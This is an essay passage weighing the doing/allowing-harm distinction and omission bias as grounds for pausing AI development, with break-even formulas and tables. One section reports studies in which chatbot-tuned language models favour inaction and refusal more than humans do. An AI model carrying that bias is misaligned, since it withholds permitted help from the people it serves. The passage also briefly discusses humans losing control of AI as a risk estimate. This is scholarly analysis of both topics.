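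## Whether the intuition behind the distinction can be trusted

Officials are not the only people who fear causing deaths more than failing to prevent them. Psychologists call the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act omission bias. Calling this a bias implies that it is a mistake, but defenders of a moral distinction between doing and allowing harm treat much the same judgements as evidence about morality. Experiments can't settle that disagreement, but they can show what affects these judgements, and a judgement that changes with the wording of a question is poor evidence.

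### A vaccine that sometimes kills

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 20 people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill some children, not necessarily the same ones. Each person gave the highest number of vaccine deaths per 10,000 at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

Someone who cared only about the child's chance of survival would accept up to nine. The average answer was about 5.5. The average was similar, 5.75, for a law requiring vaccination, so although Sunstein and Vermeule think we should hold governments and parents to different standards, these people did not.

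In another version, the vaccine killed nobody but sometimes failed to prevent the flu. This vaccine is better than nothing if it saves even one child, yet people on average accepted no more than 7.1 deaths. Part of their reluctance therefore had nothing to do with causing harm. Comparing this figure with the 5.5 deaths they accepted from the vaccine itself suggests they counted a death it caused as about 1.3 times as bad as a death it failed to prevent. Foot's jeep case implies a ratio of more than five.

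Ritov and Baron think even this small extra weight is a mistake. Harmful acts usually involve more malice, knowledge or effort than harmful omissions, so a rule against them generally works well. But people still apply the rule where those differences are missing. Suppose someone must either kill five people or let ten die, and chance decides who the victims are. Everyone in the population is twice as likely to die if he does nothing, so everyone would prefer him to act.

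Quinn could reply that people should have a say over their own lives even when someone else can improve their odds. But the argument is strong where everyone would accept the bargain. Not everyone would accept a risky AI launch, since an 85-year-old may gain from a launch that a 30-year-old has good reason to delay.

The experiment found a second kind of reluctance. People accepted only 4.35 vaccine deaths after learning that a small group of children was susceptible and that no test could identify them, although the overall risk to a child hadn't changed. Reminders of how little anyone knows about advanced AI may similarly make people more cautious than the probabilities warrant. However, people in the experiment knew the exact overall risk, which nobody knows for AI, so information gained by waiting could change which decision is right.

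The law treats manufacturers much the same way. The Sabin polio vaccine occasionally causes polio, while the Salk vaccine sometimes fails to prevent it. According to Ritov and Baron, courts had held the Sabin vaccine's producer liable for cases the vaccine caused, but nobody had sued the Salk vaccine's producer, even though the Sabin vaccine was safer overall. An AI company likewise risks a lawsuit if its medical system injures a patient, but not if it never builds the system.

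Other research suggests that omission bias is real but modest. Ritov and Baron describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between a disease that would kill 20% of patients and a treatment that would kill 15%. In 13% of cases they refused the treatment to avoid being responsible for deaths, but most people showed no bias. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show an effect of omission, or a bias, at all. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, replicated the effect for judgements of morality and blame.

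*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.77. It also found some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger when people judged conduct or assigned blame than when they decided what to do. A legislature considering a pause is deciding what to do, so the intuition may influence it less than arguments about who "killed" whom suggest.

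### Lives saved and lives lost

Ritov and Baron mention that omission bias may also arise because people see the harm from an omission as a missed gain and the harm from an act as a loss. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the best-known experiment on this difference, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 and offered two treatment plans. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% preferred the certain option. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first plan, and that the second plan had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

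The two groups had the same choice, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and only the baseline differed. People who read "saved" tend to start from a world in which all 600 die and count each survivor as a gain, while those who read "die" tend to start from a world in which everyone lives and count each death as a loss. People dislike losing something more than missing an equal gain, and they will gamble to avoid a loss.

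The effect of slowing AI can likewise be described as either a missed gain or a loss. Suppose 10,000 patients have a fatal disease, and faster AI would produce a drug in time to save 3,000 of them, but a pause delays it. Saying "AI would have saved them" treats the 3,000 deaths as a missed gain, because the baseline is a world in which the disease kills all 10,000. The same deaths become a loss in "The pause killed them", where the baseline is a world in which the drug arrives in time.

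People can also change the baseline for a catastrophe. Someone who says that reckless developers would kill eight billion people is assuming that those people would otherwise go on living. Bostrom, who replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", starts from a world in which they are all dying already, which makes superintelligence a possible rescue.

Rewording a choice can change what people think is right, even when it doesn't change how many people live. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with almost 50,000 participants, found that describing the same facts positively or negatively shifted moral judgements by half a standard deviation. After correction for publication bias, the shift was 0.22 standard deviations.

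### Whether the distinction is only a matter of wording

Some philosophers have concluded that the intuition about doing and allowing harm is really a dislike of losses. Frances Kamm answers with a case in which everybody faces a loss. Poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill anyone without protection. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for antivenom, but she can get there in time only by running over a healthy man who is blocking the road. The five would lose lives they now have, just as he would, yet it still seems wrong to run him over.

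The case shows that loss aversion can't be the whole explanation. It also fits AI better than most cases do, because many of the people who would die during a long pause are healthy today. But the verdict is still an intuition, and Ritov and Baron object that relying on intuition begs the question when its reliability is in dispute.

Kamm also denies that people may pick whichever baseline suits them. She thinks the right baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where something else would have caused the same outcome anyway. By this standard, patients miss a gain when a company holds back its own model, because the baseline is a world without that model, but they suffer a loss when a legislature bans other people's models, because the baseline is a world in which the companies carry on. Her exception could cover much of the AI race, since a rival may release a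 similar system whatever one company does.

Camilla Colombo objects that Kamm's baseline is right only if we already accept a particular account of doing and allowing. She doesn't reject the intuition, and she regards the distinction as a useful rule of thumb for finding who is especially responsible for a harm. She argues that it works well in standard cases but less well in cases that are unusual or leave out important details.

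### When the verdict comes first

People sometimes use their moral judgment of someone to decide whether that person did harm or allowed it, although they are supposed to decide that first and base their judgment on it. *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to describe conduct as doing, rather than allowing, when they thought it morally bad. A 2020 study of end-of-life decisions reached a similar conclusion.

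There is also evidence that judgements about cause shape moral judgements, as expected. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acts and omissions affects moral judgement mainly by changing what people see as the cause of a harm. Both findings could be true, since people may start from a rough sense of what caused the harm and then adjust it to fit their opinion of the person involved.

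The runaway cart experiments by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland are consistent with this. More people said that John did harm by blocking Tom's escape when John knew what would happen than when he didn't, although his movement and its result were the same in both cases. His knowledge, which bears on blame, seems to have affected how people classified what he did.

Participants in those experiments often chose "enabling harm" as an answer, which supports philosophers who want a third category. Their answers don't prove those philosophers right, because people may intuitively draw a distinction that has no moral importance.

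Arguments about a legal pause can become circular. People who already think a pause is reckless will tend to say that it kills patients, and may then cite the killing as a reason to oppose it, while those who think a pause is wise will tend to say that it merely lets patients die. This is less of a problem when a firm holds back its own model, because the main philosophical theories agree that the firm allows harm rather than doing it.

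### Language models that prefer to do nothing

AI systems show a similar preference for inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that when asked about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time if it required action, but 99.25% of the time if it meant doing nothing new.

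Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the researchers also compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had the bias toward inaction, but the version without that training did not. Chatbot training rewards answers that people like, so a strong preference for inaction can arise without any insight into the ethics of killing. This doesn't show that the human intuition has a similar origin.

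Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road. The first question asks whether to have a friend put it down. In the second, the friend is about to do so, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other, so its answers seem to depend more on avoiding intervention than on what happens to the deer.

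The models did this in 6% to 55% of pairs, and larger models did it less often than smaller ones from the same family. In additional tests, the rate was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering lowered the average rate from 30% to 21%, but also made them more likely to intervene in both cases.

Inaction always meant answering "no" in this test, so a model that merely favours that word would look biased towards inaction. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials with ten models and found that the largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured "no" when its reasoning was turned off. Some apparent omission bias in language models may therefore come from how the answers are worded and ordered,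 rather than from how the models judge omissions.

The paired questions are still a useful test for people: would they impose a pause on AI if there were none, and would they lift one already in force? Answering "no" to both can be consistent, since someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it might object both to blocking AI that could save lives and to releasing a dangerous system. But they would have to accept that the fate of eight billion people should depend on whether a pause happened to be in force already.

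### How ordinary a case AI is

If Colombo is right, the intuition deserves more trust the more a choice resembles familiar cases of killing and letting die. A company that releases a system it knows to be lethal resembles a poisoner, even if the system is new, while one that decides not to train a model resembles someone who declines to help.

A ban is much less familiar. It stops strangers from developing cures that may never work, for patients nobody can name, to prevent a disaster that would also kill those patients. People's descriptions of such cases depend on the baseline and on their opinion of the policy, so a strong feeling that a ban does or doesn't kill patients is weak evidence.

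People may also care less about the distinction when they compare policies directly. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* reports that when people judged two policies side by side, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether a policy did or allowed it. However, the harm was to a resource rather than to people, and people might be less willing to trade lives.

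Releasing a system that will probably be safe is also an unusual case, because it imposes a small risk on everybody. It is more like the vaccine case than Foot's jeep case, where the driver knows whom she will kill. With the vaccine's weight of 1.3, the reduction in extinction risk at which a year's delay breaks even falls from 0.75 percentage points to just under 0.6. With the jeep's weight of more than five, it falls below 0.15. The 1.3 comes from 20 people's answers about an imaginary flu, so it is only a rough guide. But someone who supports a year's delay for a reduction of 0.3 points, on the ground that killing is worse than letting die, needs a reason to think the jeep is the better comparison.

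## How the size of the lost benefits bears on the case for caution

The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.15 percentage points both assume that faster AI would have saved everyone who dies during a year's delay. The share it would actually have saved, f, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.8, a fortyfold range. How much AI can do for medicine may therefore matter more to the case for caution than whether killing is five times as bad as letting die.

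None of the writers discussed so far makes the calculation below, which combines the two questions. About 62 million people die each year, so a year's delay leads to f × 62 million more deaths. If it also lowers catastrophe risk by an amount c, it prevents c × 8.2 billion expected deaths. Suppose that a death developers cause counts k times as much as a death that a pause allows. The delay then breaks even when

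k × c × 8.2 billion = f × 62 million

which gives

c = 0.76% × f/k

When f and k are both 1, this is the earlier figure of 0.75 points with slightly more exact inputs. The table shows how many percentage points of risk a year's delay must remove for other values of f and k. The weight of 1.3 comes from the vaccine experiment, and the weight of 5 comes from Foot's jeep case.

| Share of deaths AI would have prevented (f) | k = 1 | k = 1.3 | k = 5 |
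|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.15 |

The k = 1 column is right for consequentialists. It is also right for anyone who thinks a ban does harm to patients just as a catastrophe does to its victims, because k then multiplies both sides and cancels. If only the ban does harm, k multiplies the threshold instead of dividing it. With k = 5, the middle estimate of f then gives a threshold of 0.57 points.

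That is slightly less than the 0.60 points for a consequentialist who shares Amodei's hopes for medicine. So someone who thinks a ban kills patients but expects modest cures from AI should be about as willing to accept a ban as someone who sees no difference between killing and letting die and expects AI to cure nearly everything.

All these figures are a little too high because faster AI can't save patients if it kills everyone first. If the risk of catastrophe is 25%, patients lose only three-quarters as much by waiting, so every threshold falls by a quarter.

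### Counting years of life

A patient who dies at 80 usually loses fewer years than a victim of a catastrophe, who on Bostrom's figures would otherwise have lived another 40 on average. If a cure would have given each patient g more years, the threshold becomes

c = 0.76% × f/k × g/40

Nobody knows g, so the next table assumes 10 years in the low case, where most of the patients are old, 20 in the middle case, and 1,400 in the high case, where AI stops ageing. In the high case, each victim of a catastrophe would also lose 1,400 years, because AI would have stopped their ageing too, so 1,400 replaces the 40 in the formula.

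| Case | Years each patient loses | Years each catastrophe victim loses | k = 1 | k = 1.3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (f = 0.02) | 10 | 40 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |
| Middle (f = 0.15) | 20 | 40 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| High (f = 0.8) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Counting years of life rather than deaths therefore strengthens the case for caution if AI brings ordinary medical progress, but makes no difference if AI stops ageing. This is why Bostrom's stopping rule, which is based on years, gives nearly the same result as counting deaths.

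### What a single multiplier leaves out

Using k assumes that killing differs from letting die only in how much it counts, and many defenders of the asymmetry don't think of it that way. Kagan criticised the assumption that moral factors add up and asked why they should add rather than multiply, but multiplying is just as much of an assumption. Kamm holds that the same property can matter differently in different contexts, a view that *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls her Principle of Contextual Interaction. If she is right, a weight derived from the case of a driver who runs over one man may not apply to a developer who puts everyone at a small risk.

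Some people think that no amount of benefit could justify killing an innocent person. For them k is infinite and the threshold is zero, so any delay that lowers the risk at all is worthwhile. But if their rule treats running a risk of killing someone as killing, it also forbids driving a car. If it doesn't treat risk that way, it may not apply to a developer who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster.

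A more common view is that the constraint on killing can be overridden when enough is at stake. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism* gives the example of killing one person to save billions, which is permissible because the ratio of benefit to harm is so large. If the ratio is what matters, the formula still works with a larger k. Someone who would kill one person only to save at least a thousand has a k of 1,000, and would accept a year's delay for a reduction in risk of less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

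It works less well if the constraint stops applying once enough lives are at stake. All deaths then count equally, so k falls to 1. The size of the lost benefits would matter in two ways, because a high f would mean more deaths from waiting and might also remove the extra weight on killing. Using a weight of five in the low case and one in the high case would raise the threshold from 0.003 points to 0.60, a factor of 200.

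The formula also treats a 1% chance of killing someone as a hundredth as bad as killing them. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the riskier the conduct that led to it, because taking a greater risk shows more disrespect for the victim and undermines his security more. On this view, k rises with the risk. If it rises steadily, cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 20% to 19% does more moral good than cutting it from 2% to 1%, although both save the same expected number of lives.

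Contractualists such as Scanlon refuse to add up harms and benefits across different people, as Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, so for them no value of k is right.

### The paralysis argument

A strict asymmetry also has trouble with harms that nobody can foresee. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) start with a drive to the supermarket. The car slightly delays other people on the road, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which child is born. That child may grow up to cause a fatal crash, or may replace someone who would have caused one. The child's descendants will make similar differences, so over the centuries the drive could both cause and prevent thousands of deaths.

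MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to shaking a box that contains a pair of enchanted dice. Whoever shakes it gets a dollar. A low roll saves someone's life, and a high roll kills someone. People who accept the asymmetry should leave the box alone, because for them neither a dollar nor a chance of saving a life makes up for a similar chance of killing someone. But driving to the supermarket is much the same gamble, with groceries in place of the dollar, so by that reasoning they shouldn't do that or almost anything else.

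The argument needs two principles. One is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The other, which Kagan pointed out, is that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. The jeep case depends on both, since a driver who runs the man over also actively rescues five people. Developers who launch a risky system to cure diseases would be in the same position.

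MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that people should remain inactive is absurd and therefore counts against the principles behind it. In their view, the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on improving the long-term future.

They also reject the idea that we can ignore any harm that is sufficiently unlikely, using another example. Suppose you are about to press a button that brings you a modest benefit, and the chance that it will kill one person is just low enough to ignore. You then learn that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. You should clearly reconsider. Similarly, a developer can't dismiss a small risk of killing everyone just because people ignore equally unlikely harms when they drive.

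Advanced AI could change how almost everyone lives and therefore who is born, so few things would have more unforeseen victims. The same is true of a worldwide pause, which legislators would have to act to impose. Taken strictly, the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm seems to forbid both releasing a model and voting to stop it. So anyone who supports a pause because killing is worse than letting die needs a reply to the paralysis argument.

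In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) defends the view that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when, judged beforehand, the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm. A drive to the supermarket will have unforeseen victims in the distant future, but it is as likely to help any particular person then as to harm them. On this view, the harm to those victims therefore counts no more than harm the driver merely allows, and the drive is permissible.

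Releasing an AI model may change who dies in a car crash in 2090, but it doesn't make any identifiable person more likely to crash, so k is 1 for those deaths. If the model might escape control, releasing it does raise the risk to people now alive, and the full weight applies. A pause also affects who is born, which gets no extra weight, but it makes a patient waiting for a cure more likely to die. If a ban does harm rather than allowing it, Unruh's reply gives no reason to discount the patient's death.

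The extra weight given to doing harm is harder to apply when a choice raises a person's risk in one way and lowers it in another. An early launch might make an 85-year-old more likely to die in a catastrophe but less likely to die overall. If only the overall risk matters, developers who launched early would owe him no extra justification. On that view, if a launch would lengthen everyone's expected life, as Bostrom thinks it might, the extra weight would disappear.

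MacAskill and Mogensen give a reason to resist this when they discuss a similar defence. They use a case of Kamm's in which a town is considering an ambulance with an on-board AI that won't let it brake for a pedestrian if stopping would result in the deaths of a greater number of patients inside. Everyone in the town is equally likely to need the ambulance and to be in its way, so buying it would make everyone safer. They think the town still would not be permitted to use it.

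People who agree can reject a dangerous launch even if it would lengthen everyone's expected life. But Kamm's ambulance runs people over by design, whereas an AI catastrophe would be an accident. Ordinary ambulances also hit pedestrians by accident occasionally, and towns may still use them. The comparison with Kamm's ambulance gets stronger as developers know more clearly how dangerous their system is.

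### What a delay buys

The thresholds only specify how much a delay has to improve safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much a delay might improve it. Gan considers the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and the first that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Strict safety rules reduce the risk to about 40% in the same example, and Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. He describes all these numbers as judgments rather than estimates.

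In the model, running the current system and training a stronger one are both dangerous. A pause stops the training but not the danger from the current system. During the pause, safety research makes every later system safer. For a 12-month pause to reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of research has to remove 8.3% of the danger still to come.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up from month to month. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% risk corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. The value of a short pause, per month, is

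m × A − w

where m is the rate at which research reduces later hazard, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or 0.117. That is a reduction in hazard, not in probability. A pause of one month lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

Three percentage points is far more than the reduction in risk needed to break even. A month's delay has to remove only a twelfth as much risk as a year's, which is 0.06 points if f is 1. Even if a ban counted as doing harm to patients, the catastrophe counted only as harm allowed, and k was 5, the month's delay would have to remove only about 0.3 points.

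A pause is worth less the later it starts, and one that starts after month 15.9 makes a catastrophe more likely. By then the existing system is already dangerous to keep running, and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. The value of a pause also depends on what the developer does during it. If the developer moves computing power from training to safety research, pausing is worth 0.255 a month at the start and remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

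This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause late. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learned early becomes useless. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the first day to month 9, but starting then lowers the risk by 48 points instead of 45, so the timing matters little. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the danger continued after that, a late pause would be more valuable.

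Gan's model assumes that a pause would work, so it is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than as evidence that a pause would work. At the assumed productivity, a month's pause at the start removes about 4% of a 75% risk but about 8% of a small one, so even when f is 1, the pause breaks even at a full-speed risk of only 0.8%. If the full-speed risk is 5% but safety research is only a tenth as productive, the month removes about 0.03 percentage points of risk, which is enough to break even if f is 0.15 but not if f is 1.

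Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so it is hard to promise patients that a slowdown will be short. Gan considers a regulator who caps each company's hazard at about 1.6% in any month and promises that no advance will arrive more than a year late. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes, no policy can meet both conditions. In Gan's simulations, a developer that obeys the cap falls 12 months behind at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. If the risk at full speed is still 75%, the slowdown in the last two cases makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer spends so long running dangerous systems.

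How much a delay helps also depends on rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms in a race where the risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, both stop before the technology passes a definite point. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster, and they always do if they also trust each other too little.

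If one firm pauses and no other firm follows, the pause may add almost no safety. But it would also deprive patients of little, because a rival would probably develop many of the same cures. The safety gained and the benefits lost in the break-even calculation both shrink, unless the pause puts a less careful firm in the lead.

### A pause that buys no safety

Slowing down can even increase the risk. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to a small share of computing power raises the 75% risk by about five points, because the developer spends longer at each dangerous stage. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer then gets through the later stages faster. The pause result assumes that a sudden jump in capability is no more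 dangerous than a gradual rise to the same level, but Bostrom fears that the jump might be worse.

A pause that doesn't make a catastrophe less likely is hard to defend on any of the views. If c is zero, the size of k doesn't matter, because there are no expected killings to multiply. Barnett would count the patients who died and find no benefit to weigh against their deaths. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would see the settlement of space postponed without becoming more likely. Even if the pause only allowed the patients to die, as defenders of the asymmetry could say, allowing deaths still requires a reason. Pierson's hope that institutions would use the time to prepare might supply one, but that benefit would have to be worth the deaths by itself.

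Another argument for such a pause is that everyone would get an extra year of life before facing the danger. On Bostrom's figures, that year is worth very little compared with the 1,400 years that a successful launch would bring. It would be worth having if AI were so dangerous that launching it would always be a bad bet. But the same would then be true of every later year, so this is an argument for never building AI rather than for a pause.
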